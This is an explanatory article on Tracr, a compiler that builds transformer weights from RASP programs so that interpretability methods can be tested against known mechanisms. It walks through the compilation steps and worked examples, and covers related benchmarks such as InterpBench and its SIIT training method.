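# Tracr: transformers compiled from known programs to test interpretability methods

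## Why interpretability methods need models with known mechanisms

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. This gives interpretability researchers a transformer whose inner workings they already know. David Lindner, János Kramár, Matthew Rahtz, Thomas McGrath and Vladimir Mikulik of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released Tracr in January 2023. Sebastian Farquhar joined as a co-author for the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

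Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. Those weights ordinarily come from gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers little by little until the network's outputs fit its training data. Nobody chooses the algorithm or writes it down, so models with known mechanisms are hard to find. A researcher may conclude that a handful of components compares two dates, and may well be right, but has no ground truth, meaning a known mechanism, to check this against. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) start from the problem that it is often unclear whether an interpretation has succeeded when the learned program is unknown. Tracr writes a compiled model's weights from a source program without any training, so that program is the ground truth.

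The difficulty has remained through several generations of methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem, since different methods use metrics that cannot be compared.

### Transformers, circuits and ablation

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel between layers. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs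 of all earlier layers, and information stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. A final linear map turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Attention heads and MLPs do the reading and writing. An attention head moves information between positions. For position i it computes a weight A_ij for every position j, and these weights sum to 1. It then adds to the stream at position i the vector

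W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and where in the stream it puts the copy. The weights themselves come from the dot product of a "query" vector at position i with a "key" vector at position j, followed by a softmax, the function that turns arbitrary scores into positive weights summing to 1. So where a head looks is a separate matter from what it carries over. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position by itself and moves nothing between them.

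Every component reads a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can draw the whole model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to any later one that reads its output, even if their layers aren't adjacent. A circuit is the part of this graph that carries out a given task. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2 small's graph has about 32,000 edges.

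Researchers ablate nodes and edges to learn which ones matter. They replace a component's activation (its output on a particular input) and see whether the model's answer changes. The result depends heavily on what they replace the activation with.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is easy to do, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. The average keeps information that is constant across those inputs, such as the fact that a name belongs in this position, but removes information that varies, such as which name it is.

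Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The prompt "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so if copying in a component's activation from that prompt shifts the answer towards "Paris", the component has to do with landmarks. Using an Italian version of the original prompt instead would identify the components that track language. Researchers usually call this replacement an interchange intervention when they use it to compare a model with a known program.

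*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours both mean and resample ablation over zero ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual activations. The mean is disputed because an average of many activations may be a vector that no real input produces, an objection that Lawrence Chan and colleagues raised in 2022 against both means and zeros. Conmy and colleagues, who report this objection, prefer resampling for the more practical reason that more interpretability projects had used it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice, since every replacement value occurs naturally in the network.

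### Circuits found by hand as an answer key

Without a ground truth, the obvious substitute is a circuit that researchers have carefully traced by hand. The best known comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and later break off after the words "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. On average, the model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To measure the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it matches the full model's performance, the researchers mean-ablated everything outside it. The logit difference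 fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's.

Despite this good score, Wang and colleagues did not consider the circuit settled. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing this job before took it over. They counted eight of these backup heads. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two components that can each do the same job to an OR gate. If either one is enough, ablating only one changes little, so a search that ablates components one at a time can miss both.

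Faithfulness did not reliably show what a circuit was missing. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup heads and some of the heads that work against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so it scored as more faithful than the more complete circuit. They therefore devised a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compared how the two behaved. Randomly chosen sets of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect. The circuit also contains no MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

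Conmy and colleagues used the indirect-object circuit and others like it to grade search algorithms, but warned that such circuits probably include superfluous edges and omit important ones. Their version of the indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges. If an algorithm returns an edge that is not among them, the algorithm may be wrong or the reference circuit may be incomplete, and the comparison cannot distinguish the two. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) also cautions that circuits found by hand may be unreliable as ground truth.

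The labels that people attach to components are just as uncertain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in the model Pythia-160M that earlier work had called a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary text samples, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. They also found a newer problem, which is that a language model can recall published answers. The language model Claude Opus 4.1 listed the heads in the indirect-object circuit by layer and number without any experimental results. An AI agent built on that model could score well on this circuit partly from memory, though its accuracy collapsed when they scrambled the experimental results heavily enough.

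A task may not have a single correct circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the same copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but in every model except the smallest, a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A circuit found by hand may therefore be one of several that work equally well, and an algorithm that returns a different one is not necessarily wrong.

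Without an answer key, researchers can rank circuits by faithfulness, but the ranking can be misleading. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that search algorithms had produced for four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on fresh prompts. The error rate also depended heavily on the kind of ablation. For a task about comparing years, with circuits that the researchers had altered on purpose, it was 4.4% under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. The test on fresh prompts itself relies on resample ablation, so it can't replace ground truth either, but two scores that disagree this often cannot both be good guides to the mechanism.

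### What Tracr's authors wanted it for

Lindner and colleagues proposed four uses for compiled models, and the most relevant here is as test cases for interpretability tools. For example, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a layer's activations to find out whether the layer represents some feature. A probe's success is hard to interpret in a trained model. In a compiled model, the researcher knows which layer first writes the feature and in which dimensions, and can check whether the probe's result agrees. Enough such test cases could form a library and eventually a benchmark. Lindner and colleagues considered passing these tests only a minimum requirement for a method.

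The Tracr paper also suggests replacing parts of a trained model with compiled parts. A researcher who believes a component performs a certain step can write that step as a program, replace the component with the compiled version and check whether the model still works. Neel Nanda and colleagues had done something similar by hand with a transformer that does modular addition, and its performance improved, which is strong evidence that their explanation was right. Tracr compiles whole models, so it would need some adaptation for this use.

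Compiled models can also isolate a phenomenon that is hard to study in trained models. Lindner and colleagues' example was superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. They could see which features came to overlap because they knew all the features from the start. They also hoped that reading compiled models would help people build intuition for how a transformer can implement an algorithm, but cautioned that trained models may do it in other ways.

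### RASP, the language of the programs

Tracr's programs are written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* so that a programmer can express only what a transformer's flow of information allows. Almost everything in RASP is a sequence operation, or s-op, which is a function that takes the input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. The built-in s-op `tokens` returns the input, and `indices` returns the positions, counted from zero. For the input "hi", `tokens` returns "hi" and `indices` returns [0, 1].

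Elementwise operations build new s-ops by working on each position separately. On "hi", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2], and `tokens == "h"` gives [true, false].

To move information from one position to another, a program needs a pair of operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and returns a square table of ones and zeros with a row for each query and a column for each key. An entry is 1 where the comparison holds. With three positions, so that `indices` is [0, 1, 2], consider

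`select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)`

The row for query 1 marks the keys smaller than 1, which is only the key 0. No key is smaller than 0, so the next row is empty, and the row for query 2 marks the keys 0 and 1:

```
1 0 0
0 0 0
1 1 0
```

`aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values in the marked columns. With the values [10, 20, 30], the top row gives 10, the empty row gives 0 by convention, and the bottom row gives 15, the average of 10 and 20. The result is [10, 0, 15].

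A few lines of this go a long way. The program below reverses its input:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For a three-token input, `opp_index` is [2, 1, 0], so each position selects the one at the opposite end and copies its token. DeepMind uses this program as the introductory example in Tracr's documentation, where the compiled transformer turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the 1s in each row. If the table marks equal tokens, these counts are the number of times each letter occurs, so "hello" gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many times it can repeat a step.

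Each operation has a counterpart in the network:

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | The input embeddings, with which the residual stream begins |
| Elementwise operations | MLPs |
| `select` | The attention pattern of a head, that is, its weights A_ij |
| `aggregate` | The weighted average that the head computes and adds to the stream |

In the example, the row 1 1 0 corresponds to attention weights of ½, ½ and 0. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so the empty row has no direct counterpart and Tracr needs a workaround for it.

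Weiss and colleagues used this correspondence to work out how many layers and heads a program requires. They then trained a network of that size, in some cases adding a penalty when its attention patterns strayed from the program's. One such network reached 99.9% accuracy on a counting task, with attention patterns that looked much like the intended ones. But its weights still came from gradient descent, so they would still have to check how well it matched the program. Tracr computes the weights directly from the program, without training.

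## How Tracr turns a program into weights

Tracr first translates a RASP program into an intermediate language called Craft, then turns the Craft version into ordinary weight matrices. Lindner and colleagues compare RASP to a high-level programming language, Craft to assembly language and the weights to machine code. Craft is a small linear-algebra library in which every dimension of a vector has a name, such as `tokens:x`. A Craft component can read from `tokens:x` and write to `is_x`, and Tracr needs to match these names to rows and columns of a matrix only at the very end.

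Their main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes what fraction of the tokens up to each position are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second line makes each position select itself and every position before it. The third line averages the marks over the selected positions.

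### The six steps

Tracr first traces the program into a graph. The graph starts from `tokens` and `indices`, every operation becomes a node, and the output is the end point. In this program, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

**Step 2: infer the values each variable can take.** Tracr can do this because the user fixes a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length before compiling. If the vocabulary is "x" and "y" and the maximum length is three, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The inferred set always includes every value that occurs, and sometimes includes values that never occur.

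Tracr needs these sets to determine how to store each variable in the residual stream. It stores a categorical variable as a one-hot vector with one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds a 1, and the others hold 0. Tracr stores a numerical variable as a number in a single dimension. Variables are categorical by default, so the programmer has to mark the numerical ones.

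The categorical encoding usually takes more space, but attention scores in Tracr can only depend on categorical variables. Averages need the numerical encoding, because the average of the one-hot vectors for 1 and 3 has ½ in each of those two dimensions, which is not the one-hot vector for 2. An attention head can therefore carry categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token at a time. A program that breaks this rule may still compile, but the resulting model then gives wrong answers without any error message.

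**In step 3, Tracr translates each operation into a block of the model.** Elementwise operations become MLPs. Each MLP has two weight matrices separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If the input is categorical, the MLP is a lookup table. For `is_x`, the table has 1 for `tokens:x` and 0 for every other token.

A function of two categorical variables needs one hidden unit for each pair of values. The unit for a pair computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the dimensions for the two values. This gives 1 if both dimensions are 1 and 0 otherwise, so exactly one unit is active. The second matrix maps that unit to the answer for its pair.

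Numerical inputs have no separate dimensions to look up. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains, Tracr divides the range of possible values into buckets and gives each bucket an output. Tracr determined in step 2 which inputs can occur, so it can place the buckets around them.

A `select` and the `aggregate` that uses it become one attention head. The `select` determines W_QK, which combines the head's query and key matrices and controls where the head attends. The `aggregate` determines W_OV, which combines the value and output matrices and controls what the head copies. For `prevs`, W_QK contains a 1 for every pair of positions where the key's index is no larger than the query's. Both indices are one-hot vectors, so multiplying them by this matrix reads off one entry. The inputs to attention have to be categorical because any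 comparison between one-hot vectors can be written as a table of ones and zeros. W_OV copies from `is_x` to `frac_prevs`.

In the fourth step, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers. Its transformers alternate between attention and MLP layers and always start with attention. The MLP for `is_x` can go in the first MLP layer, but the head for `frac_prevs` uses that MLP's output, so it has to go in the second attention layer. The resulting model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

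Tracr finds the longest path from the input to each node and uses the path's length to choose that node's layer. It then tries to merge layers whose blocks can run in parallel. For example, one program calls `frac_prevs` twice, once for opening brackets and once for closing brackets, and subtracts the results. It needs only four layers because both calls run in parallel and the last MLP does the subtraction. Finding the smallest possible model is a hard optimisation problem, so Lindner and colleagues used rules of thumb that give a correct but sometimes unnecessarily deep model.

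**Step 5: Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream.** The parts are orthogonal (they share no dimensions), and Tracr reserves them throughout the network, so writing one variable never changes another.

The `frac_prevs` model has a 14-dimensional stream for inputs of up to five letters (a, b, c or x), not counting the start token described below. Lindner and colleagues label every dimension. Five hold the position and six hold the token: one for each of the four letters, one for the start token and one for padding. Another, called `one`, is always 1. These 12 make up the input embeddings. The last two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, are both numerical. `prevs` needs no dimension because it exists only as an attention pattern.

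**Step 6: assemble the weight matrices.** After step 5, the model is complete in Craft. Tracr then merges parallel blocks, splits W_QK and W_OV into the usual query, key, value and output matrices, and sets the size of the transformer to fit. The result runs in Haiku, a neural-network library. Only this last step depends on the library, so a researcher who wants to use a different one can leave the earlier steps unchanged.

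### Running the model

On the input x, a, c, x, the first attention layer changes nothing. The first MLP layer then fills in `is_x`, and the second attention layer fills in `frac_prevs`:

| | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the final "x", two of the four tokens so far are "x", so the answer is 2/4. The last MLP layer does nothing, and the model's output is the value in the `frac_prevs` dimension. A researcher can follow the whole computation by printing the residual stream after each layer.

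The extra column belongs to the start token, or "bos", for "beginning of sequence", which must begin every input to a compiled model. Tracr uses it to work around empty rows, where a position selects nothing. Without a start token, a row of zeros would give every token the same score and hence the same weight, as if the program had selected all of them.

Tracr gives the start token a score of ½, between the 1 for selected tokens and the 0 for unselected tokens. It does this by adding a term to W_QK that links the constant dimension `one` in the query to the start token's dimension in the key. Every position has a 1 in `one`, so every position gives the start token this score. Tracr then multiplies all scores by 100 before the softmax.

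In `frac_prevs`, the position of "a" selects two tokens, the first x and itself:

| | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score × 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | ≈ 0 | ≈ ½ | ≈ ½ | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so each selected token gets

e¹⁰⁰ / (2e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + 2) ≈ ½

The start token gets about 10⁻²², and the unselected tokens get even less, so the head averages 1 and 0 and writes ½. Without the multiplication by 100, the selected tokens would get only about 0.30 each, the start token 0.18 and the two unselected tokens 0.11 each, so the head would mix in tokens that the program never selected.

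If a position selects none of three tokens, the start token scores 50 and the others 0. Its weight is

e⁵⁰ / (e⁵⁰ + 3) ≈ 1

When a row is empty, the head attends only to the start token and writes 0, as RASP prescribes. Lindner and colleagues note that trained models sometimes use their first token as a similar default.

### Counting and sorting

An average alone doesn't give the number of selected tokens. If a position selects three tokens that are all "x", the average is 1, just as it is for one token. RASP's `selector_width`, which counts the selected tokens, therefore needs another method.

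Weiss and colleagues showed how to build it from other RASP operations, but Tracr has a more efficient version that uses the start token, which RASP programs themselves cannot access. This time the start token scores 1, the same as a selected token, so the head always attends to it. If a position selects w tokens, the head divides its attention equally among 1 + w tokens. It copies only the start token's own dimension, which is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. The output is therefore the start token's weight:

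x = 1 / (1 + w)

Solving for w gives

w = 1/x − 1

An MLP does this last calculation, using one bucket for each of the few possible values of x (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). It also erases what the head wrote at the start token's position, because later blocks rely on nothing being there. `selector_width` therefore always takes up one attention layer and one MLP layer. To compute `length`, which the reversal program needs, Tracr selects every token and counts them with `selector_width`.

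With counting available, sorting takes four lines:

```
less = select(tokens, tokens, <)
place = selector_width(less)
move = select(place, indices, ==)
result = aggregate(move, tokens)
```

The idea is that a token belongs at the position equal to the number of tokens smaller than it. For the input [3, 1, 2]:

| Token | Smaller tokens | Start token's weight x | Target position 1/x − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
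| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first attention layer and the first MLP layer compute these target positions. In the second attention layer, each position attends to the token with that target position. Position 0 attends to the 1, position 1 to the 2 and position 2 to the 3, so the output is [1, 2, 3]. The last MLP layer again does nothing.

The Tracr paper prints the first line of this program with "<=", which appears to be a slip. Lindner and colleagues describe the line as selecting smaller tokens, and "<" is used both in DeepMind's code library for Tracr and in *TracrBench* (2024), a paper about getting language models to write RASP programs. With "<=", each token's count includes the token itself, so the target positions for [3, 1, 2] become 3, 1 and 2. Nothing goes to position 0, the 1 and the 2 land one place too late, and the 3 is assigned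 position 3, which doesn't exist.

This short program needs a wider stream than `frac_prevs`. In Lindner and colleagues' example, with the numbers 1 to 5 as vocabulary, the model has 25 dimensions. The target position alone takes six, one for each value from 0 to 5, because the next attention layer needs it as a categorical variable. The dimension for 5 is never used, since a token can't be larger than all five tokens in the input when it is one of them.

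The program also works only if all tokens are different. In [2, 1, 2], both 2s have one smaller token, so both are assigned to position 1 and position 2 stays empty. DeepMind's library handles repeated tokens by adding a small multiple of the index to each token before comparing them. With a maximum length of 5, it turns [2, 4, 1, 2] into [2, 4.2, 1.4, 2.6]. Different numbers keep their order, and the earlier 2 now comes before the later one. But these sums must be categorical variables too for attention to use them, so five numbers and five positions require 25 dimensions just for the adjusted tokens.

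### What Tracr's version of RASP leaves out

Tracr accepts a slightly restricted version of RASP. Among other changes, it requires a start token and explicit marking of numerical variables. The compiled transformers have no layer norm, a standard operation that rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer. Layer norm would change a stored number such as 1/3 by an amount that depends on everything else in the stream.

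Attention in RASP can also go in both directions, whereas most language models use causal attention, in which a position can only attend to itself and earlier positions. Tracr can compile for causal attention, but some programs then need changes. `frac_prevs` gets simpler because it no longer has to exclude later tokens itself. `length` stops working because a position can't count later tokens without attending to them.

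Like RASP, Tracr has no loops that run as long as the input requires. ALTA, a later compiler inspired by Tracr, supports loops and can compile programs to Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. A transformer compiled with ALTA can add numbers or compute parity (whether a count is odd or even) by a method that doesn't depend on the input's length.

The most consequential restriction is that programs cannot freely combine selectors. In RASP, a programmer can write

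`select(A, B, ==) or select(C, D, ==)`

to select every token that meets at least one of the two conditions. Weiss and colleagues used a combination like this to sort lists with repeated tokens.

The obvious way to combine two selectors in one attention head is to add their W_QK matrices. A token then scores 2 if it meets both conditions, 1 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither. This works well for "and" if the start token scores 1½, because only tokens that meet both conditions score higher, and after the multiplication by 100 they receive practically all the attention. Lindner and colleagues credit a user of the forum LessWrong with spotting a mistake in their earlier treatment of this case.

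The same sum fails for "or". Suppose one token meets both conditions, a second meets only one and a third meets neither. The first two should each get a weight of ½. Instead, their scores after scaling are 200 and 100, so the first gets almost all the weight and the second gets only about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A smaller multiplier does not help, because the unscaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 are evenly spaced, so any multiplier that suppresses the third token also suppresses the second.

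Lindner and colleagues proved that if the two selectors, A and B, read separate variables, no W_QK can produce "A or B" except in very limited cases. Where B's condition holds, "A or B" selects a token regardless of A, so all such tokens must have the same score. This is only possible if the effect of A's key on the score does not depend on A's query. But where B's condition fails, the selection should depend only on A, and most selectors need the key's effect to depend on the query. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` matches each query with a different key. The exceptions are when one selector is constant, or when each selector picks the same keys for every query that selects anything.

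If both selectors read the same two variables, there is no problem, because the programmer can write a single `select` with a more complicated condition. Otherwise, the workaround is to create variables whose values are pairs:

```
select(product(A, C), product(B, D),
       lambda (a, c), (b, d): a == b or c == d)
```

Each pair is one categorical value, so the head again reads from a simple table and can implement any condition. However, encoding pairs requires more dimensions. If A and C have 10 possible values each, they take up 20 dimensions separately but 100 as a pair, and three such variables combined take up 1,000. DeepMind warns in its code library that variables of this kind can lead to very large models.

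Tracr could make this conversion automatically, but Lindner and colleagues decided against it. The conversion is inefficient, and the pairs require additional MLPs, so a selector would no longer correspond to exactly one attention head. They still compiled programs for all the tasks in Weiss and colleagues' paper, though they had to rewrite a few.

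## How compiled weights differ from trained weights, and attempts to close the gap

A model compiled with Tracr is easy to read because every variable has its own dimensions and every selector has its own attention head. Gradient descent does not produce models like this. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. Researchers who tune a circuit-finding method on such models may fit it to properties that trained models lack.

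*TracrBench* recommends compiled models for testing methods but not for developing them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that compiled weights are readable because of how the compiler writes them, whereas a trained model would have to become readable through its training objective.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences. Their layers come from hand-written matrices, and each feature lines up with particular dimensions of the residual stream. Attention in RASP is binary, which limits the algorithms that a program can express. RASP programs also return a definite answer, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. RASP therefore cannot express a component that only raises or lowers some of these probabilities, as components of real circuits often do. For example, some heads in GPT-2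 small lower the probability of the correct name.

Some of these differences would be easy to remove. For example, researchers could rotate the residual stream so that each feature was spread across many dimensions. The computation would stay the same, but nobody could read a feature off a single dimension. Lindner and colleagues still expect compiled models to remain simpler than trained ones, and doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

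### What a pass or a failure shows

Lindner and colleagues call passing a test on a compiled model a "minimum bar", because a method may pass by relying on the model's unusually neat structure. For instance, a method that examines one dimension of the residual stream at a time could recover every variable in `frac_prevs`, but would fail if the stream were rotated.

A method's failure on these models seems more informative than its success. *TracrBench* argues that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which are simpler. If so, failing on a compiled model disqualifies a method. Gupta and colleagues, who built more realistic models, similarly argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these tiny models will not find it in a state-of-the-art language model. They call this a "worst-case analysis", a confusing name because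 the argument only works if the models are easy cases.

Simpler models aren't always easier, though. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might rely on properties that only trained models have, and their sorting program provides an example. In its second attention layer, position 0 attends to the token whose target position is 0. That token scores 100, the start token 50 and the others 0, so the token's attention weight A is about 1 − e⁻⁵⁰. Several fast circuit-finding methods estimate a component's importance from gradients, meaning how much the output responds to a tiny change in the component's activation. A softmax weight responds to a change in its own score at the rate

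A(1 − A) ≈ e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

A purely gradient-based method would therefore assign almost no importance to the target positions, although the model cannot sort without them. Resample ablation avoids this problem because it replaces the whole target position, which sends tokens to the wrong places. The gradient-based method might do well on a trained model with less extreme attention.

Gupta and colleagues found something similar in their own models, which had very small gradients. They suspect that training the models to perfect scores made the gradients small, and that the small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. They did not test sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's activations into many rarely active features, because their models have too few features for a meaningful result.

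It therefore matters why a method failed. Missing a head because another head could do the same job is a serious warning, since GPT-2 small has such backup heads too. A failure caused by vanished gradients is only weak evidence about language models.

### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues made a first attempt at more realistic models by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For a compiled model with D dimensions, they trained a single D × d matrix W, with d smaller than D. The model multiplies by W whenever a layer writes to the stream and by Wᵀ whenever a layer reads from it. All other weights stay as Tracr wrote them. Gradient descent adjusts W to minimise the sum of two losses:

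L_out = loss(f(x), f_W(x))

L_layer = Σ_i (h_i(x) − h_W,i(x))²

Here f(x) and f_W(x) are the outputs of the compiled and compressed models, and h_i(x) and h_W,i(x) are the outputs of their i-th layers. The output loss is cross-entropy for categorical answers and squared error for numerical ones. This loss pushes the compressed model towards the same answers as the compiled model, and the per-layer loss pushes it to compute them in the same way.

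The `frac_prevs` model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with practically no loss of performance, but performed worse with fewer than 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, Lindner and colleagues found that the features the program needs (the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept separate dimensions. The features for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, since the program only checks whether a token is "x".

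The five position features ended up in superposition. Only one of them is active at a time, so this fits earlier findings in very small networks, where features tended to overlap if they were rarely active and did not occur together. Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not sort the features by usefulness in this way.

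In the compressed model, the direction for `is_x` partly overlapped with the direction for the token "x". The program computes `is_x` from the token, so the two carry almost the same information, and the model stored some of it only once. This result went beyond the earlier work, which had studied networks of at most two layers with very simple algorithms.

The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which Tracr stores as a one-hot vector but the compressed model seems to store as a number in a single dimension. The compressed model was therefore no longer running exactly the program Tracr had compiled, even though only W could change and the per-layer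 loss penalised such deviations.

Lindner and colleagues see this as a setback, because the compiler's labels are no longer exact ground truth, but also as a chance to learn which encodings networks prefer. Giving gradient descent more freedom, for example with a different W for each layer, might have made the models more realistic, but it would also have left more room for them to depart from the program. Gupta and colleagues think compression doesn't change enough, because it leaves the model's structure alone and components that are entirely zero stay zero.

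### Training a model to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead used gradient descent to train new transformers, called semi-synthetic models, and forced them to follow the mechanism of a compiled model. The method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers first match each component of the compiled model to a component of the new model. During training, they run both models on a base input, but replace the activations of matching components with the activations each model produces on a source input. The goal is for both models to produce the same output after this replacement.

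Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) adds a third loss to the two that IIT uses:

| Loss | Intervention on the new model | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | None | The correct answer for b |
| Interchange | Replace a component in the circuit with its value on s | The compiled model's output after the same replacement |
| Strictness (SIIT only) | Replace a component outside the circuit with its value on s | The correct answer for b |

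Gupta and colleagues explain the need for the strictness loss with a model that should compute 3x + 2. It has three nodes, and only one of them, here called A, belongs to the circuit. Suppose A computes 3x + 2, B computes x, C computes −x, and the model adds them up. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the results are:

| Intervention | A | B | C | Output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
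| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Replace A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| Replace B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

IIT includes only the first two checks, and this model passes both. But B and C affect the output, so a method could justifiably include them in the circuit and still be marked wrong against the answer key. The strictness loss penalises the 8 in the last row.

Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of components outside the intended circuit. In the IIT models, several of these components changed the output when replaced. In the 16 SIIT models they studied most closely, replacing any one outside component's activations changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and almost never in most models.

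*InterpBench* contains 86 semi-synthetic models. According to Gupta and colleagues, 85 come from RASP programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the collection, lists 84 models from programs and two for versions of the indirect-object task. The InterpBench models have up to four heads per layer, while compiled models usually have one or two. The spare heads lie outside the circuit, and an interpretability method should exclude them. Most models took one to eight hours to train on a single GPU.

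GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from *TracrBench*, for which Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer assembled 121 programs. They chose simple tasks, most of which language models had suggested, and asked GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each. GPT-4 wrote only 49 correctly, so they wrote the other 72 by hand.

Each program had to run without errors, give the right answers on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile into weights. The compiled transformer then had to give the right answers on the same inputs. This last check catches programs that compile into faulty models without an error message.

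### How realistic the semi-synthetic models are

Gupta and colleagues compared SIIT models with compiled models and with ordinary transformers they had trained on the same tasks. For `frac_prevs`, they measured the difference between weight distributions using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 6.87 between the trained and compiled models, but only 0.16 between the trained and SIIT models. This shows that SIIT removes the excess of zeros, but not that the weights are arranged as in a trained model, since shuffling the numbers in a weight matrix would leave their distribution unchanged.

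Gupta and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour. They ran ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that finds a circuit by removing edges one at a time, at several removal thresholds. After each run, they mean-ablated everything ACDC had rejected and measured the model's accuracy. Across thresholds, the accuracy of SIIT models correlated at 0.80 with that of trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. IIT models reached 0.86, perhaps because the components outside their circuits are less constrained, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference from SIIT too small for a firm conclusion.

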